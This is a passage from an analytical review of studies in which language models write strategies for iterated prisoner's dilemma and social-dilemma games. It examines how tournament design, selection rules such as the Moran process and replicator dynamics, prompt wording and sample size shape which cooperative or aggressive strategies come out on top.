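Pal and colleagues ran tournaments in which the two effects are easy to tell apart. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Their prompt called the moves L and R and avoided the usual language of the prisoner's dilemma. They asked each model 50 times what it would do in the opening round, and 50 times after each of the four possible results of the previous round. How often a model chose each move in these five situations defines a complete strategy that remembers only the previous round. They used these strategies to calculate the expected score of every pair, so chance in the matches did not affect the scores.

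Fifteen such tournaments used neutral prompts and varied the termination probability, the payoffs or the wording. Claude won 12 of them when the ranking included matches between each strategy and its own copy, and 11 when it didn't. It never finished below third.

Claude's 15 victories are less varied evidence than victories against 15 different sets of opponents would be. In 14 of the tournaments Claude used the same strategy, Forgiver, which defects only after being exploited in the previous round. Claude's opponents were always the same four models, although their strategies changed somewhat.

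Forgiver would do much worse against Always Defect. It would alternate between cooperating for 0 points and defecting for 1, averaging 0.5 points a round in a long match, while Grim Trigger would average almost 1. Under the neutral prompts, only Gemini came close to always defecting, and only when the payoffs heavily penalized cooperation. Pal and colleagues conclude that Forgiver succeeds "in the world of LLMs", which is fair if limited to these five models and these prompts.

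The ranking in the baseline tournament also depended on a single opponent, Gemini. Claude, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama all scored 3 points a round against one another, so they would have tied without it. Gemini defected in 9 of its 50 opening moves. GPT-5 scored 2.9792 points a round against it, Claude 2.9791, Llama 2.97 and GPT-4o 2.85, and they finished in that order, with Gemini last. GPT-5 therefore placed ahead of Claude because it scored 0.0001 points a round more against Gemini.

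The effect of the weights is much larger under a competitive prompt. When Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Try to get more points than the other agent", Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o always defected and GPT-5 almost always did. Llama's strategy was close to Grim Trigger. The totals below are the sums of each model's average scores per round against its opponents:

| | With self-matches | Without self-matches |
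|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.88 | 3.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.12 | 4.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.12 | 4.12 |
| GPT-4o | 5.12 | 4.12 |
| GPT-5 | 5.12 | 4.12 |

Llama falls from first to last when its match against its own copy is left out, even though no model's strategy has changed. The copy was Llama's only cooperative partner, and the organiser decides whether the two play each other.

Comparing prompts shows the effect of behaviour, since the five models stay the same. When self-matches were counted, GPT-5 came first in the baseline tournament and last under the competitive prompt. Under each of four prompts that encouraged fairness or kindness, all five models tied on 3 points a round. The models also tied when Pal and colleagues told them that the game would last at least ten rounds and had them play each other directly. Every model, including Gemini, cooperated throughout.

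The prompt's wording also matters when comparing studies. When told to "Maximize your own number of points", GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro defected in nearly every situation. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash received a similar instruction in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments but cooperated in most rounds. The models and the rest of the prompt differed, so we can't assume that a strategy inferred in one study describes a model's play in the other.

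### Against large sets of classic programs

Adding opponents does not necessarily make a field representative. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* describes an Axelrod-style tournament of language models against 240 classic strategies. Some matches lasted 50 rounds, a length both players knew, while others had a 0.05 probability of ending after each round and averaged 20 rounds. Each pair played 20 times with different random seeds.

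The paper's main result is that the models did as well as or better than the best classic strategies, such as Tit for Tat. It does not give ranks, name the models, or report results separately for fixed and random game lengths. Its only overall figure is an average advantage of "12.6 wins per round", and it does not explain how a round can contain that many wins. Counting wins is also a poor way to compare a player with Tit for Tat, which never outscores an opponent.

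The models accumulated wins more slowly against adaptive strategies than against others, so they would probably rank lower if more of their opponents were adaptive. The paper suggests that the adaptive strategies had found exploitable patterns in the models' play.

The paper's comparison with people is less reliable. According to the abstract, the models match or beat humans at adapting to an opponent that changes strategy mid-match, but according to the list of contributions, they do worse. In the results table, the models took 3.7 rounds to recover and the ten human participants took 5.4. The same table lists an average payoff of 4.25 and a cooperation rate of 81.4% for the models against fixed opponents. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player that cooperates that often can average at most 3.37 points a round, so either the payoff is in some other unit or one of the figures is wrong.

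Willis and colleagues used fewer classic programs, but their design is easier to interpret. They entered a model's three attitude-agents alongside 11 standard human-written programs from a 1996 tournament by Bruno Beaufils and colleagues, and repeated their own tournament 200 times. For both ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the cooperative and neutral agents did well and the aggressive agent did poorly. The attitude-agents' scores generally varied more between repetitions than those of many human-written programs, because these agents drew a new strategy for every match.

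Willis and colleagues warn that aggressive strategies might do better against other opponents. Their own head-to-head scores show when this would happen. These are the average points per round for ChatGPT-4o's strategies under the Default prompt, without noise:

| | Against aggressive | Against cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.81 | 2.09 |
| Cooperative | 1.55 | 3.00 |

An aggressive strategy scores 0.91 points a round less than a cooperative one against cooperative opponents, and 0.26 more against aggressive opponents. It therefore scores higher overall when more than about 78% of its opponents are aggressive and the rest are cooperative. For Claude's strategies under the same prompt, the threshold is about 91%. The programs stay fixed in both calculations, so the ranking reverses only because the mix of opponents changes.

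ChatGPT-4o has no such threshold with the Refine prompt. Its cooperative strategies outscored its aggressive ones against all three attitudes, so aggression would lose in any mixture of the three. Aggression could still win in a field with enough opponents that keep cooperating after a defection. Refining also markedly improved the aggressive agent's results against the human-written programs. Willis and colleagues found that the refined strategies were better largely because they cooperated more. So an entrant labelled "aggressive" in one tournament may be considerably less aggressive than one with the same label in another.

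## How the selection rule turns scores into survivors

Once every player has a score, the organiser can publish a ranking and stop, or use the scores to decide who plays next. The same scores can lead to different survivors, depending on the rule that sets how many copies each player gets.

The noiseless scores of ChatGPT-4o's strategies under the Default prompt show how much the rule matters. An aggressive player averages 1.81 points a round against another aggressive player and 2.09 against a cooperative one. A cooperative player averages 1.55 against an aggressive player and 3.00 against its own type. Suppose a population has 12 players, all of these two types:

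| Rule | Start with 4 aggressive | Start with 8 aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Round-robin ranking | Cooperative first, 2.47 to 2.01 | Cooperative first, 1.95 to 1.91 |
| Replicator dynamics | Cooperation takes over | Cooperation takes over |
| Moran process | Aggression takes over in 18% of runs | Aggression takes over in 58% of runs |
| Rule of Payne and Alloui-Cros | Aggression dies out after two updates | Nothing ever changes |

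(Replicator dynamics assumes a very large population, so that row starts from the same shares, one third and two thirds.)

### Rankings and replicator dynamics

A round-robin uses the scores once, to rank the players. In the population with 4 aggressive players, each one meets 3 others of its type and 8 cooperative players, and averages (3 × 1.81 + 8 × 2.09)/11 = 2.01 points a round. The cooperative players average 2.47 and rank higher. With 8 aggressive players the gap is only 0.03 points, but the size of the gap doesn't affect the ranking.

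Axelrod went further with the scores from his second tournament. In what he called an ecological tournament, he treated each program as a species and made its share of the next generation proportional to its current share times its current score. Let x(i) be the share of type i and f(i) its average score against the present population. Then:

new share of i = x(i) × f(i) / f̄, where f̄ = the sum, over every j, of x(j) × f(j)

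The average f̄ weights each type's score by its share, so the new shares always add up to one. A type's share x(i) grows if its score f(i) is above f̄ and shrinks if it is below. This is replicator dynamics in discrete steps. In continuous time, x(i) changes at the rate x(i) × [f(i) − f̄].

Each generation needs new scores because the opponents have changed. Paul Harrington's program was the only one in the top 15 of Axelrod's second tournament that could defect before its opponent did. It gained ground in the early generations, then declined as the weak programs it exploited disappeared, which a single round-robin could not have shown.

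In the example, aggressive players start at two thirds of the population and fall to 65.2% after one generation. Their share keeps falling because they outscore cooperative players only when they make up more than about 78% of the population. The calculation involves no randomness, so repeating it gives the same result.

### The Moran process

Willis and colleagues used the Moran process. Each step picks one player, with probability proportional to its total payoff, and replaces another player, picked at random, with a copy of it. A step can still copy a low scorer or remove a high scorer. In a population of 12, this chance matters a great deal, and the worse type sometimes takes over.

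With two types, it is possible to calculate how often this happens. Let N be the population size and i the number of aggressive players. Write f(i) for an aggressive player's average score and g(i) for a cooperative player's:

f(i) = [1.81 × (i − 1) + 2.09 × (N − i)] / (N − 1)

g(i) = [1.55 × i + 3.00 × (N − i − 1)] / (N − 1)

The number of aggressive players rises by one when the process copies an aggressive player and removes a cooperative one, and falls by one when it does the reverse. The chance of a fall divided by the chance of a rise works out at γ(i) = g(i)/f(i). The probability that aggression takes over from i players is then:

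x(i) = [1 + γ(1) + γ(1)γ(2) + … + γ(1)γ(2)…γ(i − 1)] / [1 + γ(1) + γ(1)γ(2) + … + γ(1)γ(2)…γ(N − 1)]

If scores made no difference, every γ would be 1, so the numerator would be i and the denominator N. This gives the neutral baseline i/N.

In the example, γ is 1.37 with one aggressive player, 1.02 with eight, 0.96 with nine and 0.84 with eleven. The denominator is 35.26. The numerator is 6.51 when 4 players start out aggressive and 20.56 when 8 do, so the probability that aggression takes over is 18% in the first case and 58% in the second. Under neutral selection, the probabilities would be 33% and 67%. Selection therefore lowers aggression's chances from both starting points, but aggression still wins more often than not when it starts with 8 players, because it has only 4 opponents to displace.

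Willis and colleagues point out that these aggressive strategies are evolutionarily stable, meaning that a cooperative newcomer scores less than the aggressive players when they make up almost the whole population. With 12 players of two types, the formula puts aggression slightly below its baseline even when 11 players start out aggressive, although Willis and colleagues expected it to beat the baseline if it began with more than two thirds of the population. Aggression takes over 91.4% of the time, against a baseline of 91.7%. The lone cooperative player scores less at first, but if its type reaches four players by luck, that type scores higher from then on.

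Adding the same amount to every payoff also changes the result, because the formula uses ratios of scores. If every payoff rises by 10 points (T = 15, R = 13, P = 11, S = 10), the differences stay the same and, provided that the strategies play as before, so do the ranking and the 78% threshold. But the ratios move closer to one, which weakens selection. Aggression then takes over in 30% of runs that start with 4 aggressive players and 65% of runs that start with 8, close to what chance alone would produce. A participation bonus added to every score would weaken selection in the same way.

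### Good invaders and good defenders

A round-robin with one copy of each entrant provides little information about how a strategy does once it is common. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* by running Moran processes, without mutation, for all 13,366 pairs of 164 strategies from the Axelrod-Python library. Population sizes ranged from 2 to 14, and each strategy started with one copy, half of the population, or all but one. They averaged each strategy's fixation frequency over its opponents and ranked the strategies by how well they invaded from a single copy and how well they resisted a single invader.

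| Strategy | Rank as invader, population of 2 | Rank as invader, population of 14 | Rank as defender, population of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Strategy | 1 | 23 | 1 |
| Always Defect | 2 | 101 | 102 |
| TF1 | 7 | 46 | 2 |
| Evolved FSM 16 | 31 | 1 | outside the top 16 |
| Extort-2 | 43 | 152 | 133 |

With two players, the formula reduces to f/(f + g), a player's share of the points in one match. Always Defect does well here because it outscores its opponent and never meets a copy of itself. In larger populations it does meet copies, and it earns only 1 point a round against them. Knight and colleagues conclude that one can infer almost nothing about larger populations from two-player results.

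The best invader at 14 players, Evolved FSM 16, is a finite state machine, a program that moves between a fixed set of internal states during a match. Starting from a single copy, it took over the population in 21% of runs on average, against a neutral baseline of 7%. Its designers had trained it, like most of the other leading invaders, to get the highest average score in tournaments. These programs typically don't defect first but do retaliate.

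It makes sense that programs trained for round-robins invade well. A lone invader has no copies to play, so its score comes entirely from matches against the other type. A type with 13 of the 14 places gets nearly all of its score from playing itself, and different strategies excel at this. Collective Strategy cooperates on the first move, defects on the second, and afterwards cooperates only with an opponent that did the same. This "handshake" lets its copies cooperate with one another while defecting against nearly everyone else. With 13 copies, Collective Strategy kept the population in 99.8% of runs, against a baseline of 93%.

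Knight and colleagues trained three machines on how often they reached fixation when they started with half the population, and two of the three developed a handshake that nobody had designed. TF1 opens with two cooperations and a defection. Defecting this early lowers its score against other strategies, which may retaliate for the rest of the match, so a strategy like this would probably do badly in a round-robin with one copy of each entrant. Training simpler strategies that remember only the previous round usually produced Grim Trigger.

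The averages weight every opponent in the library equally, so they depend on which opponents it contains, as round-robin scores do. Each run also involved only two types, and a third could change the outcome of a contest between a good invader and a good defender.

### Squaring, rounding and topping up

Payne and Alloui-Cros used a rule of their own. After each phase they took these steps:

1. Divide each type's total points by its total moves to get F, its score per move.
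2. Average F over the types present, counting each type once however many copies it has.
3. Multiply the type's number of copies by (F / mean)².
4. Round to the nearest whole number. A type with less than half a copy dies out.
5. If the population is now too large, remove players one at a time from the lowest-scoring type that still has any. If it is too small, add copies of the highest-scoring type.

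They squared the ratio to make selection stronger, but rounding often cancels this. A type with n copies gains one by rounding only if its score is at least √(1 + 1/(2n)) times the mean, and loses one only if its score falls below √(1 − 1/(2n)) times the mean:

| Copies now | Gains a copy at | Loses a copy at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% above the mean | 29% below (dies out) |
| 2 | 12% above | 13% below |
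| 3 | 8% above | 9% below |
| 5 | 5% above | 5% below |
| 8 | 3% above | 3% below |

A type with two copies needs about four times as large an advantage to grow as a type with eight. Early luck therefore helps later, since a type that has gained a few copies can grow with a much smaller lead. A type with only one copy left is hard to remove by rounding alone.

The rule also doesn't carry small advantages over from one phase to the next. In the example that starts with 8 aggressive players, the cooperative type scores 0.9% above the mean of the two types and the aggressive type 0.9% below. Step 3 gives 4.07 and 7.86 copies, and step 4 turns these back into 4 and 8. The next phase therefore starts from the same population and, if the players score their averages again, ends the same way. The cooperative type would gradually take over under replicator dynamics.

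The adjustment in step 5, by contrast, can turn a tiny difference into a large one. In the tournament of advanced models at p = 0.10, Bayesian doubled from two copies to four after the first phase. To double through rounding alone, it would have needed a score 32% above the mean. Alternator and Suspicious Tit for Tat each lost a copy in the same phase, and any places left empty go to the top scorer, so Bayesian probably got at least one of its new copies from the adjustment.

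The three-model showdown is a more serious case, because Payne and Alloui-Cros draw conclusions from it about the models' characters. The rule could have taken two copies from GPT-4o mini after the third phase even if it scored practically the same as Claude, Bayesian and Gemini. The population was four copies of Claude, five each of Bayesian, Gemini and GPT-4o mini, and one Random player. Suppose the first four types averaged about 2.8 points a move and Random averaged 1.9. The mean over the five types is 2.62, because each type counts equally, however many copies it has. The four stronger types are then 7% above the mean, and rounding up gives Claude 5 copies, the other three 6 each, and Random 1, which makes 24 players for 20 places. Step 5 removes Random and then takes three copies from whichever of the other four scored lowest, even if it was behind by only a thousandth of a point. If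 that was GPT-4o mini, the result is 5 copies of Claude, 6 each of Bayesian and Gemini, and 3 of GPT-4o mini, which is the population that Payne and Alloui-Cros report.

If Random had averaged 2.2 instead, rounding would have left every type with the same number of players, as happened one phase earlier from the same population. These scores are invented, since Payne and Alloui-Cros don't list scores for the showdown, but the example shows that the survival of two of GPT-4o mini's five copies could depend on how well a single Random player did. The final count of six Gemini players to three GPT-4o mini players is therefore poor evidence that Gemini played much better.

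### The population that never changed

In the tournament of advanced models at p = 0.25, each of the 12 types had two copies in every phase. Payne and Alloui-Cros call this an "equilibrium sweet spot", where the chance of the match ending is high enough to punish naive strategies but low enough for cooperation to last.

Under the selection rule, a population with two copies of each type stays the same whenever all the types score between 13% below and 12% above the mean. This is a much weaker condition than equilibrium under replicator dynamics, where every surviving type has the same score because any type that scored higher would grow.

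Payne and Alloui-Cros list scores for only the two language models in this tournament. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked fourth with an average of 2.718 points a move, and GPT-4o mini ranked eighth with 2.657, so the types in the middle of the ranking scored between these two figures. If the mean was also in this range, a type would have needed about 3 points a move to gain a third copy and could have dropped to about 2.3 without losing a copy. Two players get 3 points a move each by cooperating in every round, but hardly any type could average that in a field that includes Random, Alternator and Suspicious Tit for Tat.

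Rounding removed the advantage of Gemini's 2.3% lead over GPT-4o mini at every update. Without rounding, squaring would have made the lead worth 4.6% a phase. If the lead had held, Gemini would have ended with 20% more copies than GPT-4o mini after the four updates between five phases.

Rounding is enough to explain why neither model's numbers changed, and the population counts don't support the claim of a stable balance. We can't tell whether the other ten types were close to the limits without their scores. In the matching tournament of basic models, one type did cross a limit. Prober lost a copy and Tit for Tat gained one, which was the only change in five phases. The simplest check would be to run the same rule with 240 players instead of 24. Each type would then have 20 copies, and a score about 1.2% above the mean would be enough to gain another.

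### Imitation among hundreds of users

The 2026 study in which Willis and colleagues simulated hundreds of agents used a different kind of selection, which they call cultural evolution. Each of 512 simulated users has an AI assistant, defined by a model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and an attitude (Selfish or Collective). After playing, each user looks at one other user, chosen at random, and may copy that user's model and attitude. The probability of copying is:

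1 / (1 + e^(−β × (their payoff − own payoff)))

Payoffs run from 0 to 1, and the strength of selection, β, is 1. A user copies someone with an equal payoff 50% of the time, someone whose payoff is 0.1 higher 52.5% of the time, and someone whose payoff is 1 higher, the maximum, 73% of the time. Each model and attitude also has a 0.25% chance per generation of being replaced at random, so no type takes over permanently. Willis and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 2,000 generations each and report average population shares over the last 100 generations. These shares can't be compared directly with fixation frequencies.

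The users play three games other than the prisoner's dilemma, in groups of 4 or 64, for 20 rounds. In the public goods game, players choose whether to contribute to a pot that is doubled and shared equally. In the collective risk game, everyone gets a benefit if at least half of the group contributes. In the common pool game, players harvest a resource that can run out. Welfare is the group's total payoff on a scale from the worst possible (0%) to the best possible (100%).

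| | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) describes the study as finding that newer models make outcomes worse, and contrasts this with his own finding that cooperation still does well in Moran processes with 12 players. However, the findings in the study's May 2026 workshop version concern three current models, and it doesn't compare newer models with older ones. The remaining contrast is that selfishness wins in large groups, while cooperation usually wins in the two-player game. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether the selection rule or the population size explains this difference.

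Neither seems to be the main reason. Willis and colleagues used the same rule and the same 512 users for both group sizes, yet welfare in the common pool game fell from 91% to 15% when the groups grew. The rule by itself favours aggression only slightly more than the Moran process does. Suppose the 12 players in the earlier example imitate one another under this rule, one at a time and with scores divided by 5 to fit the scale. Aggression then takes over in 26% of runs that start with 4 aggressive players and 62% of runs that start with 8, both below the neutral baseline.

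A large population makes selection more reliable. An advantage of 0.1 hardly affects any single decision to copy, but it makes a rare type grow by about 5% a generation, enough to double in 14 generations. Chance often cancels out this growth among 12 users but seldom among 512. However, a large population speeds up the spread of whatever scores best, which could just as easily be cooperation.

The games themselves explain more. A contributor to the public goods game gives up 1 point and gets back 2 divided by the group size, a net loss of 0.5 points in a group of 4 and 0.97 in a group of 64. Players also see only how many others cooperated in the previous round, so they can't retaliate against a defector without hurting everyone else, as they can in the two-player game.

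GPT-5.4 Mini appears in both studies and shows the difference well. Its aggressive strategies in Zúñiga Bolívar's two-player matches defected almost all the time, and their opponents defected back. They averaged about 1.1 points a round against cooperative strategies, which earned 3 from one another, and they took over in only 2% of the runs that began with equal numbers. In groups of 64, users with the Selfish version of the same model made up 65% of the population in the public goods game and 80% in the collective risk game. (The two studies asked for strategies in different words, so these are not the same programs.)

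Small groups also helped Collective users because, when the simulation forms groups of four at random, some consist entirely of Collective users, who do very well and attract imitators. This almost never happens in groups of 64. Willis and colleagues report that the results are sensitive to the strength of selection, although larger groups carried the greater risk at each strength they tried.

### How much of a result is chance

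A fixation frequency estimated from n independent runs has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of √(q(1 − q)/n), where q is the true frequency. For a frequency near one half, this is 5 percentage points at 100 runs and 2.2 at 500. Estimates usually fall within two standard errors of the true value. The difference between two frequencies is less certain than either of them, with a standard error of about 7 points if each comes from 100 runs.

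Willis and colleagues ran each condition 100 times. In the condition used for the example, but with neutral agents included, aggression took over in 14% of runs from the balanced mix and 66% from the biased one. The 14% is four standard errors below the neutral baseline of 33%, so selection almost certainly worked against aggression there. They took the 66% to mean that aggression had neither an advantage nor a disadvantage, but 100 runs are too few to rule out a moderate disadvantage. Neutral agents score almost the same as cooperative ones. If they are counted as cooperative, the formula gives 18% and 58%, as in the example, and both observed figures are within two standard errors of these. The three percentages listed for the biased mix add up to 102%, so at least one is slightly wrong.

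The formula is only an approximation for attitude-agents, because it assumes that each pair of types always gets the same scores, and an attitude-agent draws a new strategy for every match. Knight and colleagues found that the formula matched their simulations perfectly for strategies without randomness, but not for random ones.

Zúñiga Bolívar's 500 runs per condition reduce sampling error, and he gives an example. At 100 runs, cooperation appeared to take over more often with noise than without it for Gemini 3.1 Pro under the Default prompt. At 500 runs this pattern disappeared, and he concludes that it was sampling error. That is likely, but he had also corrected the sets of strategies in the meantime, which could have contributed. His conclusion still mentions 4,800 runs in total, which is the number for 48 conditions with 100 runs each, while 500 runs each would make 24,000.

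More runs don't reduce the element of chance in the strategies themselves. All the runs in a condition draw on the same 25 programs per attitude. If the model happened to write a few unusually good aggressive programs, aggressive strategies would have an advantage in every run, and the standard error would not show it. Zúñiga Bolívar acknowledges that he didn't generate new sets to check. A researcher could ask the model for several sets of 25 and compare the fixation frequencies between them.

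A single run can't show how much results vary by chance. If a type takes over in the only run, the true rate at which it takes over could be anywhere from 2.5% to 100%, with 95% confidence. Each of Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments was run only once. The tournament in which nothing changed is a partial exception, because its five phases repeat the same round-robin. Anyone with the published logs could compare each type's scores across those phases to see whether Gemini's 2.3% lead over GPT-4o mini is larger than the chance variation in scores.

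## How the starting population changes which disposition takes over

The starting mix can change which disposition does best, because it changes which opponents everyone meets. But a disposition that starts with more players also takes over more often by chance alone. If aggressive players take over more often when more of them are present at the start, researchers need to work out how much of the increase is due to chance.

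### The share a type needs in order to grow

Suppose that a large population contains two types, X and Y, and that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Let G be the number of points by which X outscores Y against an X player, and L the number by which X falls short of Y against a Y player. If both are positive, each type does best among its own kind. X then outscores Y when its share of the population is above

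L / (L + G)

Above this threshold, X spreads until it takes over, and below it X dies out. If G is zero or negative while L is positive, no share is large enough for X to take over.

Take X to be Tit for Tat and Y to be Always Defect. The expected score from a match is the sum of the payoffs from each round, each multiplied by the chance that the match gets that far, as *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* sets out. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this gives:

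| | Against Tit for Tat | Against Always Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 3/(1 − δ) | δ/(1 − δ) |
| Always Defect | 5 + δ/(1 − δ) | 1/(1 − δ) |

Against a defector, Tit for Tat scores 1 point less than Always Defect would, because it cooperates in the first round. Against another Tit for Tat player, it scores (4δ − 2)/(1 − δ) points more than Always Defect would. When δ is above 1/2, Tit for Tat therefore outscores Always Defect on average if its share of the population exceeds (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1).

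| δ | Gain against Tit for Tat | Loss against Always Defect | Share Tit for Tat must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 16 | 1 | 1/17 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 1 | 1/5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | no share is enough |

In the 1,000-round matches that Willis and colleagues used, the gain is 1,996 points and the threshold is 1/1,997.

A type's basin of attraction is the set of starting mixes from which it takes over. At δ = 0.9, Always Defect takes over only when Tit for Tat's starting share is below 1/17. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (2026) proves that, in a version of the game with restarts, the basin of pure defection shrinks towards nothing as the players' strategy sequences get longer.

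In some games, the starting mix matters little. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), Kimi-K2 agents wrote programs that could read each other's code. Some agents had instructions only to maximise their payoff, and others had instructions to do so cooperatively or deceptively. In one of the games, replicator dynamics favoured the first group from most starting mixes.

### Clusters and lucky invaders

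Even with a threshold of 1/17, Tit for Tat needs a way to get started among defectors. In 1981, Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton proposed that the newcomers might arrive in a cluster and meet one another more often than they would by chance. If a fraction q of a newcomer's matches are with other newcomers, it averages 30q + 9(1 − q) points per match at δ = 0.9. The defectors almost always meet each other and average 10. The newcomers do better once q exceeds 1/21, however rare they are in the population. This threshold is slightly lower than 1/17 because the defectors meet newcomers too rarely to gain much from exploiting them.

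Clustering doesn't help defectors invade in the same way. At δ = 0.9, an Always Defect player scores 10 against its own kind and 14 against Tit for Tat, both below the 30 that Tit for Tat players score with each other. Axelrod and Hamilton concluded that cooperation, once established, could resist invasion. However, clusters can't form in the language-model tournaments with 12 players, because every player meets every other.

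In a small population, a strategy can also get past the threshold by luck. If one Tit for Tat player joins 11 defectors at δ = 0.9, its expected score from its 11 matches is 99 points, while each defector's is 114. By the fixation formula, it still has a 16% chance of taking over, about twice the neutral baseline of 8%. If it happens to be copied once or twice, Tit for Tat starts to outscore defection and usually stays ahead. In *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, which uses different payoffs and a population of 100, the lone Tit for Tat player takes over 1.3% of the time, against a baseline of 1%. The takeover may not last if new types keep arriving, because Always Cooperate can easily invade the Tit for Tat population, and defectors can then invade Always Cooperate.

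### Thresholds for aggressive strategies

The same formula applies to strategies that language models write. For ChatGPT-4o under the Default prompt, the scores that Willis and colleagues report give a threshold of 0.91/(0.91 + 0.26), the 78% mentioned earlier for aggressive against cooperative players. Against neutral players alone, aggressive players need a starting share of 74% to take over. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the thresholds are 91% against cooperative players and 94% against neutral players.

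In the biased mix of 8 aggressive, 2 cooperative and 2 neutral players, ChatGPT-4o under the Default prompt starts with all three attitudes earning almost exactly the same, 1.94 points a round. Nobody plays against themselves, so each aggressive player has 7 aggressive opponents and each of the others has 8. This difference matters because there are only 12 players; in a much larger population, a 67% aggressive share would probably be too low for aggression to keep up with the others. From this starting mix, aggression does better than the other attitudes if its numbers drift up and worse if they drift down.

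Two later studies help show how common such thresholds are. In May 2026, Zúñiga Bolívar tested four newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In August, *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) tested four models from Chinese laboratories: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5.1. With the original two, that makes ten models, each tested with three prompt styles, for a total of 30 combinations of model and prompt.

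In 21 of the 30 cases, the cooperative strategies outscored the aggressive ones against both aggressive and cooperative opponents. When only these two attitudes are present, aggression is at a disadvantage in every mix, and a larger starting share helps it only by chance. In the other nine cases, selection favours aggression only when its share of the population is above a threshold, which ranges from 71% for GLM-5.1 under the Prose prompt to 99.95% for Qwen3-Max under the Default prompt. Selection would therefore favour cooperation in all 30 cases in a very large population that started two thirds aggressive and one third cooperative.

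Qwen3-Max's aggressive and cooperative strategies scored exactly what the textbook pair, Always Defect and Tit for Tat, would score in a 1,000-round match. The aggressive strategies never cooperated and averaged 1.004 points a round against the cooperative ones. The cooperative strategies averaged 0.999 points a round against the aggressive ones and 3 against one another.

### Results from the balanced and biased starts

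The table gives the percentage of noiseless runs in which aggression took over. The first figure in each cell is for the balanced start and the second for the biased start.

| Model | Runs per start | Default | Refine | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral baseline | – | 33 → 67 | 33 → 67 | 33 → 67 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 100 | 14 → 66 | 19 → 49 | 13 → 35 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 4 → 36 | 16 → 50 | 14 → 41 |
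| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 500 | 2 → 12 | 23 → 59 | 5 → 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 500 | 2 → 24 | 21 → 56 | 24 → 65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 500 | 14 → 36 | 27 → 62 | 19 → 60 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 500 | 2 → 22 | 4 → 28 | 12 → 46 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 500 | 9 → 37 | 16 → 44 | 13 → 48 |
| Qwen3-Max | 500 | 1 → 19 | 12 → 43 | 14 → 36 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 500 | 2 → 17 | 13 → 38 | 18 → 57 |
| GLM-5.1 | 500 | 8 → 45 | 23 → 55 | 21 → 70 |

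Aggression took over more often from the biased start than from the balanced one in every case, but chance alone would have added 33 percentage points. It took over less often than chance would predict in all 30 cases from the balanced start and in 29 of 30 from the biased one. The exception, GLM-5.1 under the Prose prompt, reached 70%, which is about one and a half standard errors above the 67% baseline and could easily be due to chance. Zúñiga Bolívar points out that all twelve results in the May study are below the baseline, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's 65% could also easily be due to chance, so it is too close to count as resistance to aggression.

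For Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the Default prompt, the rise from 4% to 36% is about what chance would add, although both figures are far below their baselines. ChatGPT-4o has a larger rise, from 14% to 66%. If aggression had been at the same relative disadvantage in every mix, a rate of 14% from 4 players would correspond to about 42% from 8, well below the observed 66% even allowing for the uncertainty from only 100 runs. This fits the payoffs, in which the disadvantage shrinks and then reverses as aggression becomes more common.

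The published payoffs predict most of these results well. The next table applies the fixation formula to seven of the combinations, counting neutral players as cooperative:

| Model and prompt | Aggression's threshold | Predicted takeover | Observed takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Default | none | 2 → 13 | 2 → 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Refine | none | 23 → 54 | 23 → 59 |
| Qwen3-Max, Default | 99.95% | 1 → 20 | 1 → 19 |
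| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Default | 91% | 5 → 37 | 4 → 36 |
| ChatGPT-4o, Default | 78% | 18 → 58 | 14 → 66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Prose | 72% | 22 → 64 | 24 → 65 |
| GLM-5.1, Prose | 71% | 23 → 65 | 21 → 70 |

The threshold alone doesn't predict how often aggression takes over. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has no threshold under either prompt, yet aggression took over from the biased start in 12% of runs with one prompt and 59% with the other. A threshold indicates which type selection favours in a given mix, but how strongly selection favours it depends on the ratio of the scores.

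In most cases, cooperative and neutral players take over about equally often, because models tend to write similar strategies for the two attitudes. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 under the Default prompt, for example, each took over in 49% of balanced runs. GPT-5.4 Mini under the Refine prompt is an exception. Its cooperative strategies took over in 70% of balanced runs and its neutral ones in 26%.

### How the prompt style changes the payoff gap

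Zúñiga Bolívar summarises the gap between the attitudes with his Index of Differential Capabilities. It divides the average score of aggressive strategies by that of cooperative ones, giving equal weight to aggressive, cooperative and neutral opponents. A value of 1 means the two do equally well. In the May study, the index ranges from 0.454 for GPT-5.4 Mini under the Default prompt to 0.925 for Gemini 3.1 Pro under Refine.

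The Refine prompt, which asks a model to criticise and rewrite its strategy, raised this index above its Default value for all eight models in his two studies. Applying the calculation to the payoffs from Willis and colleagues shows the same increase for ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Refining also made aggression more likely to take over from the balanced start for all ten models, and from the biased start for nine.

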